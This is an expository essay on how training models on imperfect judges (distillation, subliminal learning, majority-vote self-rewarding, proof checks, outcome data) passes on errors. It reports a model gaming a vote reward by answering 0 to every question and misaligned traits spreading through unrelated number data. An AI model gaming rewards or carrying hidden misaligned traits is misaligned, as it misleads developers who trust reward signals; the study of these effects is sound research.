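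The effect was much smaller when the teacher had memorised its training data, as the formula suggests. One teacher, an image classifier, was right on 99.98% of its training pictures, and distillation raised students' agreement with its test errors by only about 0.2 points. The researchers then trained new teachers on randomly altered pictures. These were right on only 84% of their training pictures but on 64% of new pictures, up from 61%. With these teachers, distillation raised students' agreement with the teachers' test errors by about 12 points, so the more accurate teachers passed on more of their mistakes.

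In a further experiment, the researchers trained a teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" deliberately misspelled as "tha", then counted how often the teacher and its students produced each spelling.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Control without a teacher | 106 | 665 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
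| Teacher | 454 | 285 |

At a low weight the student ignored the planted error, and at a high weight it copied the error almost completely.

The 10 extra points of agreement on the Shakespeare teacher's errors cover only roughly 4% of all characters, because the teacher was probably wrong on about 43% of them, like the control trained on the same text. If every newly shared error had replaced a right answer, the student's accuracy would have fallen by about three points, but it rose from 57.4% to 58.1%. The student had mostly replaced its own wrong guesses with the teacher's, which doesn't lower accuracy but makes the two models less useful as checks on each other.

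Agreement on right answers also has less room to rise. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the teacher and the control were each right about 95% of the time, so the control must have agreed with the teacher on at least about 95% of the pictures the teacher got right. That agreement could rise by at most about five points.

I find it more surprising that in most of the image and audio experiments, the most accurate students came from the fake teacher, which had learned nothing. With the altered pictures, for example, its best students reached 65.7%, compared with 64.4% for students of the real teacher. Part of the usual benefit of distillation seems to come from discouraging overconfidence, which doesn't require the teacher to be right about anything.

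### Errors removed and errors added

To find out whether distillation is worthwhile, a developer has to count both the mistakes it removes and the mistakes it adds. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) did this for a particle physics task in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* A jet is a spray of particles from a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. A tagger is a model that decides whether a jet came from a top quark or is "background" from lighter quarks and gluons. The test jets were simulated, so their true origin was known.

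The researchers trained five small students on the true labels, first without a teacher and then with each of six teachers. They set every model to accept half of the real top-quark jets and counted the background jets it accepted by mistake. All 30 distilled students accepted fewer background jets than the same student trained without a teacher. The table gives the results for one student with three of its teachers.

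| Teacher, from weakest to strongest | Student's mistakes where the teacher was right | Student's mistakes where the teacher was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ParT | 185 alone, 87 distilled | 329 alone, 372 distilled |
| L-GATr | 248 alone, 77 distilled | 266 alone, 299 distilled |
| ParT, first trained on another large set of jets | 303 alone, 100 distilled | 211 alone, 235 distilled |

With the strongest teacher, distillation removed 203 mistakes and added 24. The students picked up errors specific to their own teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had accepted it.

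This result seems to contradict the Shakespeare result mostly because the two studies count different things. The test set has about 200,000 background jets, and the strongest teacher wrongly accepted about 310 of them. Distillation raised the student's agreement with those errors from about 68% to 76%, or 8 points. On the jets that the teacher got right, agreement rose from 99.85% to 99.95%, or 0.1 points. By the measure that Mason-Williams and colleagues used, errors transferred far more readily than right answers here too. But the teacher was right about so many more jets than it got wrong that the 0.1-point rise removed eight times as many mistakes as the 8-point rise added.

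More generally, let $e$ be the teacher's error rate. Let $a$ be the share of items the teacher gets right on which distillation corrects the student, and $b$ the share of items the teacher gets wrong on which it spoils a right answer (both net of any changes the other way). The student's error rate then falls by

$$(1-e)\,a - e\,b$$

Suppose $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 20%. The student's error rate then falls by 2.5 percentage points if the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, and rises by 2.5 points if the teacher is wrong 30% of the time.

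In the jet study, the teacher's accuracy was a better predictor of how much students improved than the teacher's design was. Students of the weakest teacher rejected 9% more background on average than students trained without a teacher, and students of the strongest rejected 40% more.

Distillation can also pull a student towards mistakes it would not have made by itself. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the top-quark jets into ten groups by how confident the teacher was in the correct answer. In the lowest group, the teacher mistook about half of the jets for background. Students trained alone did better than the teacher in that group, and distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes.

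The true labels probably limited the damage. Every student of the weakest teacher outperformed that teacher on all three of the study's measures, which the researchers attribute partly to the labels. But the labels didn't simply override the teacher. With the study's teacher weight of 0.7 and temperature of 2, a student that fitted a single jet perfectly would be about 69% sure of the wrong answer if its teacher was 90% sure of it. A small student can't fit every jet separately, though. It has to find patterns that work across many jets, and the teacher and the label agree on most jets.

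The type of mistake matters too, as it did for learners trained on a noisy judge. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, prove this for a linear student that learns only from its teacher's answers. The student's expected squared error is the sum of the teacher's systematic error, a fraction of the random variation in the teacher's answers, and any noise in the test labels. If the test items are like the training items, that fraction is roughly the number of weights the student learns divided by the number of training examples.

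Suppose a teacher has a systematic squared error of 4 and its answers vary at random with a variance of 25. A student with 10 weights, trained on 1,000 examples, has a squared error of about $4 + 0.25$, ignoring noise in the test labels. Averaging five of the teacher's answers to each question reduces the 0.25 to 0.05 but doesn't change the 4.

### Copying the teacher and doing the task

Developers often measure a student model's progress by how closely it matches its teacher, but the match can improve while the student gets worse at the task. Suppose the true answer to a question is 10, the teacher outputs 8 and the student starts at 9. If the student learns to output 8, it matches the teacher exactly, but its error grows from 1 to 2.

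Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, write the relation between the two distances for any truth $t_0$, teacher $t$ and student $s$. With each error defined as half the average squared distance,

$$E_{t_0 s} = E_{ts} + E_{t_0 t} + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0 - t)(t - s)\big]$$

The student's true error is its distance from the teacher, plus the teacher's error, plus a term that depends on whether the student differs from the teacher in a helpful direction. At the start of the example, the three terms are 0.5, 2 and −2, so the true error is 0.5. Once the student copies the teacher perfectly, the first and last terms are zero, and the student has the teacher's error of 2.

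They then study a simple neural network whose teacher can't represent one factor that affects the truth. Strengthening that factor's effect doesn't change the student's training or its distance from the teacher at all, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which contain no trace of the factor. But it does increase the student's distance from the truth, and that distance grows faster for more complex tasks. The theorem compares different strengths of the factor at the same point in training, so it doesn't prove that the true error stalls or rises during training.

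Two training runs can have identical loss curves and very different true errors. A larger student may help if the student is still far from its teacher, but if it is close to the teacher and far from the truth, the developer needs a better teacher or some true labels. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the student against something other than the teacher.

A student can also match its teacher closely on familiar data but diverge from it elsewhere. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained teachers with methods meant to stop them from relying on shortcuts, such as identifying a water bird by the water behind it. They distilled these teachers into smaller students, then tested teachers and students on ordinary items and on items where the shortcut fails. The students generally agreed with their teachers on the ordinary items. On the others, they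 often diverged and tended to be less accurate, because they hadn't fully learned to avoid the shortcut.

A larger teacher didn't reliably fix this. With ordinary training, giving the smallest student a larger teacher widened its performance gap between the two kinds of item from 6.5 points to 8.1. Students learned best from teachers close to their own size. Cheng and colleagues also found unfamiliar items on which students were right and their teachers wrong, so failing to copy the teacher sometimes helped.

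These results make it risky to assume that a student has its teacher's faults and no others. A developer who has carefully tested a teacher on unusual inputs would still need to repeat those tests on the student.

### Using the teacher to find the student's errors

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, propose a way to learn from a biased teacher without copying its bias. They assume that the developer has some labeled items and wants the student to do well on other, unlabeled items, which may be of a somewhat different kind. In ordinary distillation, the teacher learns from the labeled items and supplies answers for the unlabeled ones. In their method it supplies corrections:

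1. The student predicts the labeled items, and the developer subtracts the labels to get its errors.
2. The teacher learns to predict those errors from the items.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on the unlabeled items.
4. The student moves its predictions to reduce the estimated errors, and the process repeats.

Suppose the teacher's training method is so cautious that it always reports half of what it should. If the true value is 10, ordinary distillation gives the student a target of 5, and the student stays there. With the new method, a student that starts at 0 is short by 10. The teacher reports a shortfall of 5, so the student moves to 5. It is now short by 5, the teacher reports 2.5, and the student moves to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10. The teacher's bias slows the correction but doesn't stop it. (A teacher that couldn't detect some kind of error at all would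 never correct it.)

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the new method can be far more accurate than ordinary distillation. In their analysis, the student and teacher both use kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves and penalises complicated ones, and the teacher's penalty is too strong. For some of these problems, the worst-case error of ordinary distillation stays above a fixed level however many labeled examples there are and however the developer tunes the student. With a suitably tuned student, the new method's error shrinks towards zero at the fastest rate any method could achieve from the same data. In one case where the labeled and unlabeled items are alike, the bound on the squared error is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$, so having a thousand times as many examples reduces the bound to a hundredth of its size.

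The gain was smaller on real photographs. The researchers used deliberately small teachers to classify photographs into ten classes, and corrupted the unlabeled photographs to different degrees. Ordinary distillation did slightly better when the corruption was mild, and the new method did better when it was heavy. For one of the two types of corruption reported, that advantage was much larger with the more biased teacher.

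The method needs labeled data and can only correct the student towards those labels. If the labels came from annotators who shared a misconception, the student would learn it. The developer also has to retrain the teacher in every round, which would take a lot of compute with a large language model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All the mistakes so far passed through the teacher's answers to the task itself. Removing bad answers from the training data may not keep out all of a teacher's mistakes, because a student can also pick up its teacher's traits from unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers in the required format and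 trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, while the student named it more than 60% of the time. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such rise.

Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to open questions almost 10% of the time, and some of those answers endorsed eliminating humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and students of normal teachers gave them less than 1% of the time. Other language models could not reliably detect the trait when asked to look for it in the data.

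The trait usually passed only between models that began with the same weights. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, and according to the paper they began with the same weights.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher is the starting model plus a small change $\Delta$ to its weights, and the student begins as the starting model. Let $g$ be the slope of one of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g \cdot \Delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by $\eta\, g\,(g \cdot \Delta)$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

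$$\eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whether the input was a question about owls or a list of numbers. If the student starts with different weights, its slope differs from the teacher's, and the overlap can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but only for a single small step, so it doesn't show how much of a trait will survive full training.

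The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The student never saw a handwritten digit or a label in training. It only learned to match extra outputs of the teacher, unrelated to digits, on pictures of random noise. It then recognised more than half of the digits in a standard test, but only if it had the same starting weights as the teacher.

Later work has looked for the part of the data that carries the trait. An early suggestion was that certain numbers are tied to certain words inside the model, so making "owl" more likely also makes a particular number more likely. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect doesn't depend on such ties. Most of the transfer disappeared when the student's training excluded a small set of positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens.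 Training a single early layer of the model was enough to produce the effect, but small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

The experiments involved preferences and general misalignment, so they don't show that a specific false belief, such as one about empty lists, would pass from teacher to student through a list of numbers. The effect also requires the two models to share starting weights, which rules out many pairs. That requirement may rule out fewer pairs inside a single company, where developers often train several models from the same base and use one to write training data for another.

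## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own answers?

In distillation, a student model copies a separate teacher. Developers can also train a model without a teacher or an answer key. They have it answer each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct, which makes the model itself the earlier judge.

The idea comes from self-consistency, a way to get better answers from a model without training it. The developer samples several answers to a question and keeps the most common one, which helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Majority-vote training turns this into a reward. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, set it up like this:

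1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm compares the rewards of eight of the answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely.
5. The updated model answers the next batch of questions, and new votes supply new labels.

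Developers call this test-time reinforcement learning when the questions come from the test that the model will take.

### How a wrong answer takes over

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 answers to one question. Eighteen make the same mistake, ten are correct, and four contain other mistakes. A majority vote determines the reward, so the 18 answers with the shared mistake get 1 and the ten correct answers get 0.

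The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If a share $v$ of the answers match the label, the average is $v$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. A majority answer and a dissenting answer therefore receive

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

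In the example, $v$ is 0.56, so each of the 18 wrong answers receives 0.88 and each correct answer receives −1.13. When $v$ reaches 0.9, these values become 0.33 and −3. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this algebra in *JURY-RL* to explain why models collapse onto a single answer. The more the answers agree, the more heavily the algorithm penalizes any that differ.

The penalty for each dissenting answer grows as agreement rises, but dissenting answers also become rarer, so the overall push towards the majority weakens. Out of 100 answers at $v = 0.9$, the 90 majority answers receive 30 points in total and the other ten lose 30. At $v = 0.99$, each total is only about 10. The push never reverses, and at full agreement every answer has the same reward, so the model gets no signal that could move it to a different answer.

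The same formula applies when developers train on true answers, with $v$ as the share of answers that are correct. The model then ends up always right, whereas training on a vote can converge on any answer, correct or not.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could fool a majority vote by answering "0" to every maths problem. Rahman and colleagues found Qwen2.5-3B doing almost exactly this on science questions after they had trained it with majority-vote rewards for 846 steps. When asked how much sugar to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given concentration, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0 again. All its answers agreed, so they all earned the full reward.

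Anyone who read the working could see that the model still knew how to solve these problems, but a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought training had gone perfectly.

In the same study, only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics kept its gains during long training with votes. Llama 3.2 3B became less accurate at maths while its reward rose. Votes helped a Llama model after the researchers had first trained it on worked solutions to 43,500 maths problems, and they helped more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. But the researchers had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so this fix still relied on correct answers at an earlier stage of training.

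### Why voting often works anyway

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested seven models on sets of maths and science questions, for a total of 42 combinations of model and test. Majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 31% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A few combinations got worse, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the science test GPQA, which fell from 23.5% to 21.2%.

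Some of the average gain may have little to do with the votes being right. Other researchers have found that Qwen models improve even when their rewards are unrelated to correctness. The models in this study also trained on the test questions, though without seeing the answers.

A model's accuracy can also rise sharply even as it almost stops producing correct answers to problems it usually gets wrong. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using votes among its own answers to AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and its accuracy rose from 12% to 49%. But when the trained model had 32 attempts at each problem, it solved only 50% of them, so the extra attempts barely helped. A copy trained on the true answers reached 88% with one attempt and 95% with 32, although it could have memorised some of those answers.

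It is still puzzling that votes help as much as they do, since a vote can only return what the model already tends to say. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of questions, which all change the same weights. At typical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

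Wrong labels do little damage if they push the weights in unrelated directions. Suppose a batch has 256 questions and each true label would push the weights by one unit. Most of each push is specific to its question, but about 0.15 of it, roughly what Wilson and colleagues measured, points in a direction that all the questions share. These shared parts add up to 38 units. If 64 of the labels are wrong and each adds an error of one unit, the errors add up to 64 units when they all point the same way, but only about 8 when they point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel.

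When errors and correct pushes are about the same size, the paper's general result simplifies to

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\,\rho_g}$$

$R$ is the size of the sideways push from wrong labels, relative to the whole update that true labels would give. $B$ is the number of questions and $\varepsilon$ is the share with wrong labels. $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between pairs of errors, and $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between pairs of correct pushes, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the example, $R$ is 0.19 with unrelated errors and 1.54 with identical ones. A larger batch shrinks $R$ towards zero when the errors are unrelated, however many labels are wrong, but not when they are identical.

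The measurements fit this explanation well. Wilson and colleagues compared updates from votes with updates from true answers on five models and found that, on average, the two pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. On one model, they also deliberately flipped some of the true rewards. Flipping 20% at random left the update's direction intact. Flipping a similar share by a rule based on answer length reduced the update's cosine with the correct one to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

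Giving 0 as the final answer to every question is an extreme case of a shared error. A reward model that favors confident answers would also push training in the same direction on many questions, so a larger batch wouldn't remove the bias.

The explanation holds only if the errors are specific to individual questions, the batch is well above about 50 questions, and the votes come from the current model. Labels from the original, untrained model were nearly as accurate but produced much less of the correct update. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to do worse where many questions involve the same misconception, and where training repeats the same questions until their errors build up. This repetition may help explain the Llama result, since AMC23 has only 40 questions.

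Training with true answers also gave better results in the end. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps, then had it answer each MATH-500 problem 64 times.

| Training | Problems on which the most common of 64 answers was right | Gain in accuracy of a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | |
| Majority vote | 77.2% | 23.7 points |
| True answers | 84.5% | 26.2 points |

Vote training mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting. It corrected relatively few wrong majorities. These runs were short, and the collapses that Rahman and colleagues saw could take hundreds of steps. Errors from successive steps also built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have, so the theory explains early success better than what happens later.

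### How often a confident majority is wrong

A July 2026 study suggests that bad labels can remain common even when a developer trains only on questions where nearly all the model's answers agree. The study collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in a run, to questions from AIME, a maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Agreement among a model's answers only weakly predicted whether the majority was right. The most self-consistent leading model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong.

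Taking more samples wouldn't fix this, because they would come from the same model and share its misconceptions.

Most of the rewards can also be accurate when the labels are poor. Suppose the most common of 32 answers is wrong and appears six times, the correct answer appears three times, and the other 23 answers are scattered mistakes. Those 23 correctly receive a reward of 0, so 72% of the rewards are right, but training reinforces only the wrong answer that appeared six times.

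Shen and colleagues checked the rewards while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH-500 problems. About 94.7% of the rewards were right at the start and 94.2% at the end, so the model's labels didn't become more reliable as it improved. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers (false positives).

Unsurprisingly, most of the errors were false positives. A vote produces reward errors only when the most common answer is wrong. It then rewards every copy of that answer, and there are always at least as many of those as there are unrewarded correct answers. The size of the majority is more informative. At 82%, there were only about 22 unrewarded correct answers for every 100 rewarded wrong ones, so when the vote failed, the model often had few correct answers to reinforce.

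Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to correct the votes, using questions with known answers and concentrating on cases where the majority was wrong or a minority was right. Applying it to 92,160 answers reduced the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. Final accuracy was higher than with plain voting in all nine of their comparisons, though the method still needs some questions with known answers.

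### Letting a proof decide

Chen and colleagues' method, JURY-RL, replaces the answer key with a formal proof. The model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and the method tries to prove the most common one. One language model translates the problem and that answer into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. A second checks that the translation means the same as the original. A third tries up to 16 times to write a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

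If no proof succeeds, the proposal may be wrong, or the other models may simply have failed to translate or prove it. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original problem, and giving every answer 0 would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback that slightly penalises the majority and holds a second vote among the other answers. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of all the answers and $c$ a small constant. A majority answer receives

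$$-c\alpha + c\alpha^2$$

and any other answer receives

$$\alpha(z - \bar{z}) + c\alpha^2$$

Here $z$ is the share of the other non-majority answers that match this one, and $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z$ over the non-majority answers. These rewards always add up to zero.

Suppose four of the eight answers are 12, three are 15 and one is 20. With $c = 0.1$, each 12 receives −0.025, each 15 receives 0.108, and the 20 receives −0.225. The fallback still rewards agreement, because it gives the runner-up the only positive reward without any proof that it is correct. The 20 gets the largest penalty even if it is right.

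Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on nine sets of questions about maths, code and other subjects. The table gives average scores.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof check, rewarding the majority if no proof succeeds | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
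| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL beat the majority vote on all three models and roughly matched training on true answers. The rule in the third row rewards the majority answer whether or not there is a proof, so it is the same as the majority vote. According to the paper's formulas, the second and third rows should differ only by chance, yet they differ by 4.4 and 7.3 points on the two Qwen models. Chen and colleagues take the third row's low scores as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority is harmful. Random variation between training runs, or some other difference in the set-up, seems a more likely cause. Either could be large enough to explain JURY-RL's lead over the majority vote, which was at most 2.8 points.

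The evidence that JURY-RL prevents collapse is stronger. Qwen3 1.7B kept producing varied answers to each problem while being trained with JURY-RL, but quickly settled on one answer with majority voting. When the trained models made several attempts at each maths problem, at least one attempt was right 59% of the time with JURY-RL and 53% with majority voting.

Judges' errors also affect the proof check. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted in training were correct, compared with 75.9% for a model grader. Chen and colleagues blame the steps before the proof, since Lean can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. In a separate test, about 12% of the translations that the second language model approved did not match the original problem.

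The method also takes a lot of compute. It uses three extra models with 32 billion parameters each to train a model with 7 billion or fewer. With known answers, a training step for Qwen2.5 7B took about 100 seconds, and checking proofs added about 200 seconds at first. A large model grader added 80 seconds. The added time falls later in training because the system stores its results and the model often repeats earlier answers.

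Harder problems are less likely to be checked. The translator produced a usable Lean statement for 95% of MATH-500 problems but only 67% of AIME 2025 problems. When translation fails, training relies on the fallback.

Outside mathematics and code, developers often can't check a model's answer with a proof or by running it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions by AI agents as examples of tasks that may have several good outcomes. Majority voting is also hard to use on these tasks. Two essays almost never match word for word, so a developer would need another judge to decide which ones count as the same answer. Short factual questions are easy to vote on, but no proof checker can correct a model's misconceptions about history or medicine.

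## What changes when training uses outcomes, and what if there are none?

Medicine has no proof checker, but what later happens to a patient can show whether a doctor was right. A few studies, in medicine and elsewhere, have compared judges' verdicts with something closer to an outcome for the same cases. They give an idea of what a model trained only on the verdicts would miss.

### Judges and outcomes on the same cases

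Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose knees have the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grades don't measure. To find out, researchers trained a neural network for a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*. They used about 25,000 X-rays and trained it to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades, then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

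Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on the study's questionnaire. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades cut the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the network's predictions cut it by 43%, to 6.1 points. A network that had learned to copy the grades perfectly would have cut the gap by only 9%. Similarly, Goldberg's models of clinicians did worse than a model fitted to the diagnoses.

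Whether reported pain counts as an outcome depends on what is being measured. If it is how much a knee hurts, the patient's report is about as close to the fact as anyone can get. If it is how damaged the joint is, the patient is another judge, whose report may also depend on mood and sleep. But patients probably don't make the same mistakes as radiologists, so their reports can reveal damage that radiologists have learned to ignore.

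The network had an advantage because it learned to predict pain, while the grades were meant to describe damage. Neither predicted pain very well, with the network explaining 16% of the variation and the grades 10%. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using.

Reviewers can also judge the same idea before and after someone has tried it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas for language-model projects. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each project took about 100 hours. One group of reviewers had already scored the proposals, and another scored the finished projects. Neither group knew who or what had come up with the idea.

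| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The human ideas scored higher after the projects, which could be chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further. A reward model fitted to the first scores would probably have learned to prefer the AI system's ideas. The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work and scored it highly on that assumption. The later scores are still opinions, but those reviewers could see experimental results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the study is better evidence about reviewers' foresight than about the quality of AI ideas today.

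A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening relied even less on opinion. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then waited to see which women later turned out to have cancer. If they had scored the AI system by its agreement with radiologists, any cancer that it spotted and the radiologists missed would have counted as a mistake.

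Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers, which are those found between screenings, per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be chance. By these figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So AI helped to find about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to appear between screenings.

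The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and these results came out in January 2026. Few developers could wait that long between training runs.

Outcomes are often noisy too, since a patient may recover despite bad advice. But random noise does less harm than a judge's misconception because it averages out over many similar cases.

### Cases with no recorded outcome

A more serious problem is that outcomes are often known only for cases decided a certain way. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after the 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

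Filling in missing outcomes with guesses can reintroduce the earlier judge's bias. Suppose police search one group's cars more often than another's, and a developer labels every unsearched car as free of contraband. A model trained on these labels will predict contraband more often for the first group, even if both groups carry it equally often.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly avoids the problem in bail decisions by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to return. An algorithm then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, so it also releases 80. If eight of those ten were among the 18 who failed to return, only ten of the algorithm's 80 fail to return, compared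 with 15 of the strict judge's. The researchers can count this exactly because the lenient judge released all 90.

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. But either policy would release some people judges had jailed, so the simulation depends on estimates of what those people would have done if released.

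A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a less encouraging result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings where a judge either released an arrested person on a signature or demanded cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score. Nobody knows how many bail demands were unnecessary, but randomisation makes it possible to measure whether the score changed the judge's error rate.

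To see how, let $R$ be the share of all people who got a signature release and then offended, and $S$ the share who got one and did not offend. Let $N$ be the unknown share who would not offend if released on a signature. The judge wrongly demands bail from a share $N - S$, so the total error rate is $R + N - S$. Random assignment makes $N$ the same, on average, with the score (1) and without it (0). The change in the error rate is therefore

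$$(R_1 - R_0) - (S_1 - S_0)$$

which contains only things the researchers can observe.

Showing the judge the score made no significant difference to the error rate. When shown the score, the judge still departed from its recommendation about a quarter of the time. Following the score automatically would have been worse than the judge's decisions for predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because more people who would have caused no trouble would have had to put up cash. This shows that a tool can predict risk without improving decisions, but it doesn't refute the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which used a different algorithm on different cases.

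Selective labels can also make a model rank patients worse than chance. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) which patients would have a stent or bypass operation. Doctors decide on these procedures after an invasive test, so the models learned only from patients who had been sent for it. Among tested patients, the models ranked someone who had a procedure above someone who didn't 74–77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked someone who had a serious heart problem within 30 days above someone who didn't only 38–48% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random ranking.

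This can happen when an ECG doesn't show every kind of heart disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have a hidden disease. Doctors test 90 of those 100, because of chest pain or a blood result, and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of the tested patients with normal ECGs are ill. Doctors also test nearly all patients with abnormal ECGs, whatever their other symptoms, and 40% of these patients are ill. A model trained on the tested patients will learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk than an abnormal one. But among untested patients, only about 1% of those with normal ECGs are ill, compared with 40% of those with abnormal ones.

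The choice of label made a large difference in Schubert and colleagues' study. Models trained on types of heart attack that an ECG can show still ranked untested patients correctly 68–71% of the time, but a model trained on unstable angina, which an ECG can miss, did so only 31% of the time. Part of the contrast between tested and untested patients may exist because the researchers had to use a different outcome for the untested ones. The original label also partly reflected doctors' judgment, since doctors decide who gets a stent.

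A developer who trained a coding model on what happened when users ran its suggestions would have a similar gap in the data, because nobody ran the suggestions that users rejected.

### Tests that miss what matters

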